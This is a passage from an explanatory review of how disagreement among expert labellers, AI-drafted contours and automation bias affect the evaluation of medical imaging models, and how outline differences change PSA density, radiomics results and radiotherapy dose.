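3. In each version, they treat the condition with the largest share as correct and check whether it is among the model's three suggestions.
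4. They average the results.

The model that left out melanoma scores 0.52 on this case, and a model that listed both conditions scores 0.99. A different statistical treatment of the rankings gives 0.70 and 1.00, respectively.

At a medium reliability setting, the top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. Accuracy on the whole test set differed by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, and the usual method typically overestimated it. The ranking of the four models changed when the researchers required a model to match the top two or three conditions instead of only including the first.

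The method depends on the reliability setting. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the right value is generally unclear, so they report results for a range of values. The setting covers only doubt about what the dermatologists collectively think. With enough dermatologists, that doubt would disappear, but they might still be evenly split between two conditions.

Ignoring disagreement among experts also makes a model's uncertainty estimates less reliable. Some models output a list of diagnoses long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) describes lists calibrated on majority-vote labels to include the right diagnosis 72% of the time. The lists fell short of that target by an average of 10% when measured against the individual experts' labels.

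All these methods need several labels per test image, and few public datasets have them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated labels from nine dermatologists for about 25,000 skin images, because no public study had real readers' labels for each image.

### Evidence from outside the image

Tissue samples, other kinds of scan or the patient's later course can sometimes reveal a mistake that adding more readers can't, because every reader makes it from the same image. In the stroke study, the model and the annotator disagreed on 18 scans about whether there was any damage. The researchers checked these against scans of blood flow and the side of the brain affected, and found the model was right in at least 8. Ordinary scoring would have counted all 18 as the model's errors.

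*Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used microscope images taken during surgery, which neurosurgeons had labelled with access to the matching tissue slides. A network trained on such labels agreed with the neurosurgeons' labels on 76% of the validation images. Two other raters, apparently working without the slides, agreed on 66% and 73%. The network's kappa and the better rater's were both 0.47, so the network's lead over that rater was small.

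Pathologists also disagree about tissue diagnoses. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement had a kappa of only about 0.5. A biopsy samples a small part of a lesion, so it can confirm cancer without showing where the edge lies. Doctors mostly biopsy what looks suspicious, so a test set of biopsied patients leaves out cancers that every reader overlooked.

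### A lower score at a new hospital

When a model scores worse at a new hospital, the cause may be unfamiliar images or a different way of labelling them. Researchers can separate the two by having readers from the original hospital relabel the new scans using that hospital's rules. Suppose a model scores 0.90 at its original hospital. On the new hospital's scans, it scores 0.78 against the new hospital's labels and 0.86 against the original readers' labels. The images then account for 0.04 of the drop and the labels for 0.08. The split is approximate, because readers may make more mistakes on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

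Meglič and colleagues' test of the Trondheim model comes close to this design, since the scans stayed the same and only the labels changed. Switching label sets changed Dice by 0.014 for the whole prostate, 0.029 for the peripheral zone and 0.001 for the transition zone. These differences don't measure the full effect of labelling, because neither set followed the Trondheim style. The outlines in one set were larger than the model's and those in the other were smaller, so both sets may have lowered its score.

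The labels probably matter more than the images where a written or unwritten rule defines the target. For example, the Dallas model's radiotherapy targets matched the Mayo Clinic's poorly, although automatic bladder outlines on the same scans were accurate. For a faint tumour on scans from an old machine, the images may well be the larger problem.

In Song and colleagues' study, a single panel labelled the scans from all six institutions. This rules out local labelling habits, one of the two causes of differences in a tool's score between institutions.

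### What regulators ask about reference labels

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the FDA asks companies in the draft to describe the reference standard and the annotation process for both training and test data, and to explain how they kept the two sets independent.

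The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in early October 2026. Finishing it was in the second tier of an FDA priority list from an earlier year, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets binding rules for the data used to develop and test high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must manage how people annotate and label the data, state what the data are meant to measure, and check for biases. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

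These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable they would start to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

"Free of errors" is a clear standard when a label is attached to the wrong scan, but much less clear for the edge of a faint tumour, or even for a whole organ. For example, there was no consensus guideline for outlining the prostate on MRI, even though the three commercial tools that Song and colleagues tested had FDA clearance, a European CE mark or both.

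## Whether labels drafted by AI reduce disagreement or conceal it

Models now draft many medical image labels. In radiotherapy, autocontouring software outlines the organs and sometimes the target, and a doctor corrects the outlines. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which nearly half of clinicians had adopted such software. Dataset builders also correct model drafts, as they did for the MAMA-MIA training outlines. Language models can turn radiologists' written reports into labels.

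AI drafts save time, and they may make hospitals' labels more alike before any model is trained. But doctors who correct the same draft may agree only because they all left the same mistakes in it.

### Agreement after editing the same draft

Darby and colleagues reviewed 25 studies in which readers edited outlines that software had drawn for radiotherapy. They reported that edited outlines overlapped more than hand-drawn ones in nearly all the studies. Structures with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, improved most consistently. Two studies found little benefit for lymph node regions in the pelvis and breast, and some disagreement remained in every study.

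Darby and colleagues rated 12 of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias throughout and had some concerns about the other 13. Seventeen studies took place at a single centre, and six had only two readers. In several, the same readers drew and edited outlines on the same scans within a month, so they may have remembered their earlier work. Only Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

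*Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* (Moran, Poole and Barrett, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, seven of which measured variation between readers. Some of the seven compared a model's own outlines with the readers', which doesn't test the effect of editing a model's drafts. In a 2019 study by Bi and colleagues that did test this, 11 junior radiation oncologists outlined the area at risk after lung cancer surgery in 19 patients, both by hand and by editing AI drafts. With drafts, the volumes varied 30% less and the centres of the outlines were 35% less scattered. Since each oncologist came from a different institution, the drafts probably reduced differences between hospitals as well as between individuals.

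In the HARMONY study, a clinician at each of seven hospitals in Singapore, Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands outlined 18 structures by hand on six scans from the other hospitals, and edited AI drafts on six different scans (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Multicentre evaluation of deep learning CT autosegmentation of the head and neck*). Agreement was higher on the edited drafts for all 18 structures, with the largest gains for the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves that is hard to see on CT. According to Darby and colleagues' summary, mean Dice for the left plexus rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

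Clinicians who could barely agree on where the nerves lay probably had little basis for correcting the draft. Pang and colleagues scored the edited outlines against a consensus of those same outlines, so any error that most clinicians left in place would have become part of the reference. In another part of the study, clinicians edited drafts on scans they had outlined by hand at least two weeks earlier. Their edited outlines were closer to the drafts than to the ones they had drawn by hand. They may have learned from the software, which followed international guidelines, or deferred to it. Some of the study's authors worked for the software's maker.

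### How a draft can hide an error

A simple model shows why agreement says so little about accuracy. Suppose a reader moves the draft's edge part of the way towards where they would have drawn it by hand:

final error = (1 − c) × b + c × e

Here b is the draft's error, e is the error the reader would have made by hand, and c is the share of the gap between b and e that the reader closes. c is 0 if the reader accepts the draft unchanged and 1 if the reader redraws it completely.

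The table assumes that readers close half the gap and that their own errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The typical values are root mean squares.

| Starting point | Typical difference between two readers | Average error over many outlines | Typical error of one outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank scan | 4.2 mm | 0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Perfect draft | 2.1 mm | 0 mm | 1.5 mm |
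| Draft 4 mm too wide | 2.1 mm | 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Draft 6 mm too wide | 2.1 mm | 3 mm | 3.4 mm |

All three drafts halve the disagreement, regardless of how wrong they are. The draft that is 4 mm too wide makes a single outline more accurate, so it would help the average patient. But it would be worse than no draft for training a network, because the network would learn the consistent 2 mm shift.

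Researchers could separate agreement from accuracy by randomly assigning readers to start from an AI draft or an unlabelled scan, then scoring both groups against a reference made by people who had not seen the draft. Adding deliberate errors to some drafts would show which mistakes readers catch.

### Studies that also measured accuracy

Arjmandi and colleagues found that editing software-drafted outlines can increase agreement between annotators while reducing accuracy. Two oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and, two months later, edited drafts from commercial software. The Dice score between their outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89. However, their scores against a reference agreed on by three experts fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for one oncologist and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the other. The unedited drafts scored 0.74, so the oncologists had corrected part of the error. The edited outlines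 tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, where the oncologists had changed the drafts very little. Accuracy held steady or improved for the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones.

Arjmandi and colleagues think the oncologists may have overlooked the errors or knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough for treatment. Either way, a dataset built from their outlines would contain the errors. The study had only two readers, who always drew by hand first, and its reference came from experts whose habits may have resembled the oncologists'.

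Readers have fewer errors to copy when the AI draft is accurate. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based autosegmentation in breast cancer radiotherapy*, 11 experts from two institutions outlined nine organs in 10 patients by hand and then corrected AI drafts. Their outlines varied less when they edited drafts than when they drew by hand. Their mean Dice score against the best hand-drawn outline, which an independent committee chose, was 0.88 by hand and 0.90 after editing. The unedited drafts also scored 0.90, so on average the corrections did not measurably improve the score.

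A rectal cancer study by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, came closer to the ideal design. Six oncologists worked in three pairs. For each group of patients, the pairs were randomly assigned to outline the radiotherapy target by hand, starting from a draft by the first version of the hospital's software, or starting from a draft by the second. No oncologist saw the same patient twice, so memory couldn't affect the results. Outlines that began with the second version had the best agreement between oncologists (0.95) and the best accuracy (0.94).

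However, the reference was the hospital's own treatment outlines, and the software had learned from the hospital's data, so a high score partly reflects a shared labelling style. If the hospital treated any of the test patients after it introduced the software in 2018, their reference outlines may also have started as the software's drafts.

### Drafts with known errors

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) gave physicians drafts of different quality for the same scan. They studied bladder cancer treatment in which software transfers the target from one scan to a newer one and a physician corrects it. They chose 13 places where two algorithms' edges were more than 5 mm apart and a nearby landmark, such as the pubic bone, showed where the edge belonged. Thirteen physicians corrected the drafts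 in random order without knowing which algorithm had produced each one.

The worse draft led to the worse outline in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), when it should have done so only about half the time if the physicians had fully corrected every draft. They changed the worse draft more in 119 of the comparisons, so they seem to have noticed the errors but corrected them only partly. The researchers chose places where the drafts differed a lot, so errors probably matter less elsewhere. Every physician started from a draft, so the study can't show whether a poor draft is worse than none.

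For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) chose 50 knee X-rays so that an arthritis classifier would be wrong on 15 of them, according to the labels in a public dataset. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged the images with and without the classifier, in random order and four weeks apart. Their accuracy against the dataset's labels was 60.4% without the classifier and 65.3% with it.

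A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the labels, and judged 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, seeing the classifier's answer raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in two secondary tests. Measured against the dataset's labels, the gain had been 7.7 percentage points on the borderline images and 2.5 points on the rest. The classifier had learned from the same dataset, which means that much of its apparent help came from moving students towards the dataset's conventions on images that the panel could not settle. The panel was not a reliable reference either, since its members' kappa on the five-grade scale was only 0.18 before discussion.

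Not every test finds such an effect. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, four oncologists judged whether outlines of 96 pelvic structures needed correction. They accepted only the edited automatic outline for eight structures and only the hand-drawn one for four, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 12 such cases, the study could have missed a moderate bias. Asking whether an outline is acceptable is also a poor way to detect small errors that every reader shares.

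Experiments outside medicine suggest that people rarely accept drafts blindly. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-made labels of emissions tables and showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Errors in the first three tables didn't make them noticeably more careful with the next seven. Annotators who were less keen on AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Annotators in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, left only 24% of the drafted segments unchanged. People who edit often may still be anchored, meaning their answers stay too close to the draft, because they may adjust its structure without asking whether they would have chosen it themselves.

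### Labels taken from written reports

Until recently, developers had to train a separate language model for each kind of label extracted from reports. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that large language models can now produce accurate, standardised labels from reports when given only suitable instructions. Such labels have already helped models that outline tumours, as in the pancreatic cancer work described earlier.

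Using one language model to label every hospital's reports removes differences between human labellers, but not between the radiologists who wrote the reports. Suppose radiologists at one hospital mention every small kidney cyst and those at another mention only cysts that need follow-up. If the model marks cysts as absent whenever a report doesn't mention them, the labels from both hospitals will have the same format, but "no cyst" at the second hospital will include patients with cysts that didn't need follow-up.

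A second language model can catch mistakes in reading a radiology report, but agreement between the two models is no evidence that the radiologist read the scan correctly. To check that, a project needs readers to look at some of the images.

### How much depends on the person prompting the model

With some drafting tools, the user draws a box around a structure or clicks on its centre, and the model outlines it. Researchers usually test these tools with ideal boxes or clicks calculated from the reference outline, which real users don't have.

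*Prompting with the human-touch* (Magg, ter Wee and colleagues, 2026) compared ideal prompts with those of 20 medical students. It first tested 11 models on outlining bones and metal implants on CT, then gave the best ones the students' boxes and clicks. With the students' prompts, Dice scores fell by an average of 0.021 for models that work on single slices and 0.011 for 3D models. Two students' boxes around the same bone typically overlapped by 90%, and one student's repeated boxes by 93%.

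No model was robust to differences between students' prompts. Two models produced consistent outlines when one student repeated the prompts, but less consistent ones when the prompts came from different students. The effects were small, probably because bone has a sharp edge on CT and the students had practised with feedback until they followed the instructions consistently. Prompts for a faint tumour would probably vary more, since the user must first decide how far the tumour extends.

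### Checks that a labelling project can build in

The most direct check is blind labelling, in which readers outline a random sample of images without seeing the drafts. The project then compares the sizes and positions of these outlines with those of the edited drafts. Suppose the difference in volume between blind and edited outlines has a standard deviation of 20% across patients. With 50 patients, the standard error of the average difference is 20 / √50, or 2.8%, so the project would have a good chance of detecting a consistent shift of 8%.

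When labels are categories, readers can record their own answer before seeing the model's. This gives the project a blind label for every image but takes more of the readers' time. Baltay and colleagues used this method in the sessions with the classifier, and the students' first answers were exactly as accurate as their answers in the sessions without it.

Projects also need to record the software version with each label. Wang and colleagues compared drafts with final treatment outlines across three periods at the same hospital. The average Dice score between draft and final organ outlines was 0.80 when doctors worked by hand and the researchers generated the drafts afterwards. It rose to 0.88 when doctors edited drafts from the same software version, and to 0.95 after a software update. Better drafts probably explain some of the second increase, but the first occurred without a change in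 software. Labels from one hospital may therefore change in style when the software changes, as they did in the multiple sclerosis trials. Projects that use interactive models could also save the prompts.

Comparing drafts from more than one model can show readers which areas to check. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency evaluation and performance optimization of deep learning-based auto-contouring for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, ran four commercial products on scans of 30 patients with cancer of the upper throat. The products agreed almost perfectly on the eyes and jaw but much less on the tumour and small structures such as the pituitary gland. Their mean Dice overlap with a doctor's outline of the left temporal lobe ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, so hospitals that buy different products could have different labelling styles. To combine the outlines, the researchers accept the voxels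 that every product marked, reject those that none marked, and decide the rest by comparing them with the surrounding image.

A project could randomly assign readers drafts of the same image from different AI models. If the final outlines differ according to the draft, the readers are anchoring on it. Models trained on similar labels may still make the same mistake, which this comparison would miss. Having readers outline a sample of images without seeing a draft could reveal it.

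## Whether label differences change measurements, diagnosis and treatment

Doctors use outlines to measure tumours, help diagnose cancer and plan radiotherapy. The same disagreement between two readers can matter a great deal for one use and hardly at all for another, because a measurement depends mainly on the outline's size and a radiation dose on exactly where its edge lies.

### Tumour size and response to treatment

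Cancer trials often judge response by RECIST 1.1, which uses tumour diameters. *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines lesions on CT, explains that the measurement is a lesion's longest diameter on a horizontal slice. The patient has a partial response if the total diameter of the measured lesions falls by at least 30%, and the disease has progressed if the total grows by at least 20% and 5 mm from the smallest earlier total.

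Suppose a patient's only tumour shrinks from 40 mm to 28 mm, a decrease of exactly 30%. The table shows the result when some readers draw its edge 2 mm too far out on all sides.

| First scan | Second scan | Measured diameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 40 mm, 28 mm | −30% |
| Too wide | Too wide | 44 mm, 32 mm | −27% |
| Correct | Too wide | 40 mm, 32 mm | −20% |
| Too wide | Correct | 44 mm, 28 mm | −36% |

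If a reader consistently draws tumours too large or too small, the error mostly cancels out when the same reader measures both scans, but not when a different reader measures the second. If a tumour stays at 30 mm, but the first reader draws each edge 2 mm too far in and the second draws each edge 2 mm too far out, it seems to grow from 26 mm to 34 mm. That 31% increase counts as progression. Two raters who outlined brain tumours on successive scans disagreed about trends in tumour size.

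A fairly high Dice score doesn't rule out a large error in volume. In *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy*, seven observers corrected AI-drafted targets for 10 patients with bladder cancer. Their median Dice against the reference was 0.87, but their volumes ranged from 19% below the reference to 37% above it. Volume errors can be larger when software outlines are left uncorrected. In a study by Yan and colleagues, two commercial products outlined upper throat tumours with average volume errors of 42% and 62%.

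### Radiomics

Radiomics software calculates numerical features, such as brightness, texture and shape, of the region inside an outline, and a classifier uses them to predict something about the disease. A wider outline includes more of the surrounding tissue, which can change many features at once.

Francischello, Fanni and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of annotators' experience on radiomics-based machine learning performance*, measured the effect using CT scans of 93 liver metastases from bowel cancer. A radiologist, a PhD student and two medical students each outlined the lesions. The researchers trained models on 107 features from each outline to distinguish two growth patterns. In desmoplastic growth, a rim of scar-like tissue separates the metastasis from the liver. In replacement growth, cancer cells replace liver cells at the edge, without such a rim.

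The table shows whose test outlines suited each model best, and the median area under the curve it reached with them.

| Model trained on outlines by | Best with test outlines by | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Radiologist | 0.79 |
| PhD student | Radiologist | 0.74 |
| First medical student | Radiologist | 0.77 |
| Second medical student | PhD student | 0.72 |

Three of the models performed best on the radiologist's outlines, although two of them had been trained on someone else's. Segmentation networks usually score best against the labelling style they were trained on, because the score is calculated from those labels. Here the models are scored against the growth pattern that pathologists determine from tissue, so a better outline can help even when its style is unfamiliar to the model. More experienced annotators did not always produce better models, as the first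 medical student's outlines led to a slightly better model than the PhD student's. With only 93 lesions, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested a correction they call an observer fingerprint. A standard pipeline rescales each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training reader's outlines. Suppose those outlines have a mean brightness of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a second reader's wider outlines have a mean of 90. An average lesion outlined by the second reader then gets a value of +1 instead of 0, and the model treats it as unusually bright. The correction uses the second reader's own mean and standard deviation, which brings the value back to 0. With the correction, the area under the curve rose in most comparisons between different readers, and all four models did best on the radiologist's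 outlines.

Like other ways of modelling a labelling style, this correction can remove only consistent differences. The study suited the correction well because all four readers outlined the same lesions. If a hospital calculated a reader's averages from patients who mostly had one growth pattern, the correction would also remove part of the difference between growth patterns that the model needs.

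### Prostate volume and PSA density

The prostate releases a protein called PSA into the blood, and cancer often raises the PSA level. A large healthy prostate also releases more PSA, so doctors divide the level by the volume of the prostate to get the PSA density. A common cut-off for suspecting cancer is 0.15 ng/mL per mL of prostate.

In *Variability of segmented prostate volume on MRI* (Colarieti, Venturi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists outlined the prostate in 68 men, 38 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They agreed on a method beforehand, and the mean Dice score between pairs of them was 0.87 to 0.89. The table shows their results for one man with cancer, whose PSA level was 3.40 ng/mL.

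| Radiologist's experience | Prostate volume | PSA density |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 22.5 mL | 0.151 |
| 6 years | 26.1 mL | 0.130 |
| 1 year | 19.8 mL | 0.172 |

The second radiologist's outline put this man below the cut-off. The most experienced radiologist's outline kept him only just above it, because any volume over 22.7 mL would have put him below. The same radiologist's outline of a different man led to a miss.

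The outlines from each of the two radiologists therefore led to one missed cancer among 38, or 2.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 13.8%). Colarieti and colleagues cite a similar study of 40 men in which differences between manual outlines changed the classification of 5%.

The 2.6% counts only the misses that the outlines caused. The men with cancer had an average density of 0.124 by the most experienced radiologist's outlines, so the cut-off probably missed many of them whoever outlined the prostate. The two men missed because of the outlines still had a biopsy, since the radiologist reading their scans had rated their lesions 3 on the PI-RADS scale, which was enough for a biopsy at that hospital. The outlines would have delayed their diagnosis only if doctors had relied on density to decide whether to do a biopsy.

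A difference in labelling style would affect far more patients if a model learned it. Meglič and colleagues trained networks on two label sets for the same prostate scans, and the resulting volumes differed by about 10%. A man with a PSA density of 0.160 from the network that draws smaller prostates would have a density of 0.145 from the other. If two hospitals each used a different one of these networks, they would in effect apply different cut-offs to all their patients.

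### From a target outline to a radiation dose

After doctors outline the clinical target volume for radiotherapy, they add a margin of a few millimetres for movement and positioning errors. Planning software then arranges the beams to give this target the prescribed dose while keeping nearby organs below their dose limits. Part of the tumour may get too little radiation if the target leaves it out, and any healthy tissue included in the target gets the full dose.

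In *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 12 patients with cancer of the upper throat. Four physicians from a city and a county hospital outlined the tumour and nearby organs, and three senior experts at a regional centre agreed on a reference. On average, the largest outline of a patient's tumour had 3.6 times the volume of the smallest. One planner, who did not know who had drawn the outlines, made a treatment plan from each set. The researchers then calculated the dose each plan would give to the structures in the reference.

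In plans made from the reference, 98.8% of the reference target received the full dose. That share was 8% to 11% lower, on average, in plans made from the physicians' outlines, even though the physicians had drawn the tumours much larger than the experts had. The maximum dose to the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the eyes cross, rose by an average of 60% to 151%, but the change varied greatly between patients.

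A formula that estimates the probability of controlling the tumour from dose alone gave 91.4% for the reference plans. For the physicians' plans, it was 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower on average, and almost 18 points lower for the worst-affected patient. The formula does not account for other treatment such as chemotherapy. The comparison also favours the reference plans, because the researchers judged every plan against the experts' outlines. If the experts' outlines missed some of the tumour, a physician's plan that included it would have scored lower despite being better.

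AI outlines can also change the calculated radiation dose. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (Costin, Marcu and Marcu, 2026), a physician and a physicist each outlined 10 organs in 50 patients with head and neck cancer, and the reference outlines included only tissue that both had marked. Doses calculated from the AI outlines differed from those calculated from the reference outlines by up to 4.5 grays (Gy) in the brainstem. Part of this difference may come from the reference outlines being too small.

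### Why the same Dice score can be harmless or serious

Radiation dose falls steeply just outside the target and changes slowly further away. The effect of moving an outline's edge is roughly:

change in dose at the edge ≈ distance moved × change in dose per millimetre

Suppose the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre beside the target and by 0.1 Gy per millimetre several centimetres away. Moving an organ's edge by 3 mm then changes the dose at that edge by 9 Gy beside the target and by 0.3 Gy farther away. Dice is the same in both cases because it does not depend on where the difference lies.

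*Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,995 pairs of organ outlines from 287 patients with head and neck cancer. Each pair consisted of a software draft and the version staff had corrected for treatment. In one extreme case, the outlines of a patient's brain had a Dice score of 0.99, but the maximum dose differed by 8 Gy. In another, the outlines of a cochlea, part of the inner ear, had a Dice score of 0.61, but the maximum dose differed by only 0.31 Gy.

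The average brain volume in the study was 1,382 cm³. Even at a Dice score of 0.99, two equally large outlines of a brain that size can each include about 14 cm³ that the other leaves out. If some of that tissue lies next to the target, the highest dose recorded for the brain can change a lot. By contrast, both outlines of the cochlea lay 2 cm from the target, where the dose was low and fairly even.

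The dose differed by at least 2 Gy in 229 of the pairs, and 97% of these organs lay within 2.5 cm of a target. In a second group of 91 patients from four institutions, the share was 60%, so distance from the target is a useful but imperfect warning sign. Marquez and colleagues applied both outlines to the plan the patient had already received, so they measured how an outline changes the recorded dose, not how the software would have rearranged the beams.

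For tumours, the direction of the error also matters. If a spherical tumour has a radius of 20 mm, outlines with radii of 18.5 mm and 21.7 mm both have a Dice score of 0.88. The first leaves out a fifth of the tumour, while the second includes all of it plus some healthy tissue. The margin around the target may make up for the missing tissue, but that leaves less margin for movement. Chen and colleagues found that the difference in tumour volume, which shows whether an outline is too large or too small, predicted the loss of dose better than Dice did. They also cite a study in which part of the target lost up to 11 Gy despite a Dice score of at least 0.8.

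*Clinician-AI Performance Comparison*, a researcher's summary of work on outline quality, reports that radiation oncologists struggled to predict which changes to an outline would matter for the radiation dose. In a 2021 study of glioblastoma by the ARTORG Center, a biomedical engineering centre in Bern, errors in outlining organs near the tumour often had very little effect on the dose.

### Departures from the protocol and survival

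Cancer trials provide the main evidence linking radiotherapy quality to survival. Reviewers check each patient's outlines and doses against the trial's protocol, and researchers later compare patients whose treatment followed the protocol with those whose treatment did not.

Peters and colleagues (2010) reported on a large international trial in advanced head and neck cancer. Reviewers found faults likely to reduce tumour control in the radiotherapy plans of about 12% of patients. The table compares patients who received at least 60 Gy.

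| Patients | Number | Alive at two years | Free of tumour regrowth in the head and neck at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan followed the protocol from the start | 502 | 70% | 78% |
| Plan had major faults | 87 | 50% | 54% |

A 2013 meta-analysis by Ohri and colleagues pooled trials from the mid-1970s to 2005, a period when most hospitals used older techniques. In Montefiore Einstein's *Radiation Therapy Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials Associated with Treatment Failure* (2012), which announced the early results, Ohri said that departures from the protocol increased disease progression and death by 75%. Other trials gave more mixed results. *Does quality of radiation therapy predict outcomes of multicenter cooperative group trials?* (2013) reviewed 17 multicentre studies and found that patients with poor-quality radiotherapy had significantly lower survival in five of the nine trials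 that reported survival.

Many of these departures are wrong outlines, though they also include wrong doses. *Radiotherapy trial quality assurance processes* (Brooks, Miles and Hoskin, 2024), a review of 29 studies, found frequent departures, particularly in outlining. In *Radiation Therapy in the German Hodgkin Study Group*, a study of two lymphoma trials, reviewers counted both targets drawn too narrow and doses more than 10% off as major departures. *Inter-clinician delineation variation for a new highly-conformal flank target volume* reports that a study of 174 patients with medulloblastoma, a brain tumour that mainly affects children, linked a larger number of major errors in the target to a higher risk of relapse.

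The evidence on outlines alone is weaker. In *The Impact of Clinical Trial Quality Assurance on Outcome*, Zhong, Men and colleagues (2019) studied 767 patients from another head and neck trial. Reviewers had scored the patients' target outlines as following the protocol, varying from it acceptably, or unacceptable. Tumour control in the treated area differed significantly between the first two groups. The 46 patients with unacceptable outlines did not differ significantly from either group, probably because there were so few of them. The scores were not linked to overall survival, and adding all the quality scores to a model that predicted tumour control barely improved it.

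### Whether the link is causal

Patients whose treatment departs from a protocol may differ from other patients in ways that also affect survival. In *Implementing treatment according to the guidelines is of paramount importance*, a study of 112 women with cervical cancer, those whose treatment departed substantially from the guidelines were on average seven years older and had larger tumours. The researchers also chose the cutoff between the two groups partly by looking for the smallest p-values, which tends to exaggerate a link.

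In Peters and colleagues' trial, 29.8% of patients at centres that enrolled fewer than five patients had major faults in their plans, compared with 5.4% at centres that enrolled 20 or more. Small centres may also have given worse care in other ways. Suppose half of the patients attended small centres, and that two-year survival was 50% at small centres and 70% at large ones, regardless of the patients' plans. Survival would then be 53% for patients with faulty plans and 61% for the others. This gap of about 8 points is less than half of the 20-point gap in the trial, so centre size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Peters and colleagues also found no relation between major faults and tumour stage, but patients' general health could still account for some of the gap.

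Randomised trials have the same problem. In the PORT-C trial of radiotherapy after lung cancer surgery, nearly a quarter of the patients assigned to radiotherapy refused it, and the comparison between the randomised groups found no significant benefit. *Beyond the P Value*, a guide to interpreting cancer trials, notes that an analysis of patients who followed their assigned treatment found a significant benefit, with 42.8% free of disease at three years after radiotherapy versus 30.6% without it. The refusals may have hidden a real benefit. But patients who accept radiotherapy may also be healthier, and randomisation no longer balances the groups once those who refused are left out.

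de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial investigating scheduled adaptive radiotherapy*, give a recent example of a link that probably isn't causal. In the experimental group of their head and neck trial, 64% of patients had at least one departure from the new parts of the treatment, and these departures had no significant link with tumour control. Patients whose doctors updated the plan late did survive less often, but the researchers think this was mostly because the more complicated patients had delays. The departures mainly followed the hospital. All three hospitals where an early review found problems repeated them for the rest of the trial.

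Reviewing outlines before treatment corrects many of them. Alyamani, Abrunhosa-Branquinho and colleagues (2025) report in *Radiotherapy quality assurance of the prospective randomised EORTC-1219/DAHANCA-29 trial* that the share of patients with acceptable outlines rose from 69% to 93% after reviewers sent the faulty ones back. They describe the effect on patients as uncertain. Randomly assigning patients to have their outlines reviewed before or after treatment begins would test this directly.

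### From training labels to patients' outcomes

No study appears to have tracked how the quality of a model's training labels affects patient outcomes. Studies often do not even measure how the model's outlines affect radiation dose. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that outline radiotherapy targets with the help of text or other prompts. All 13 reported Dice scores, but none examined the radiation dose.

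Chen and colleagues' formula predicted that the physicians' outlines would reduce tumour control by an average of about 1.7 percentage points. A trial measuring this effect directly would need about 4,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 91.4% to 89.7%. Differences in tumour control between models trained on better and worse labels could be even smaller, because doctors correct the outlines before treatment.
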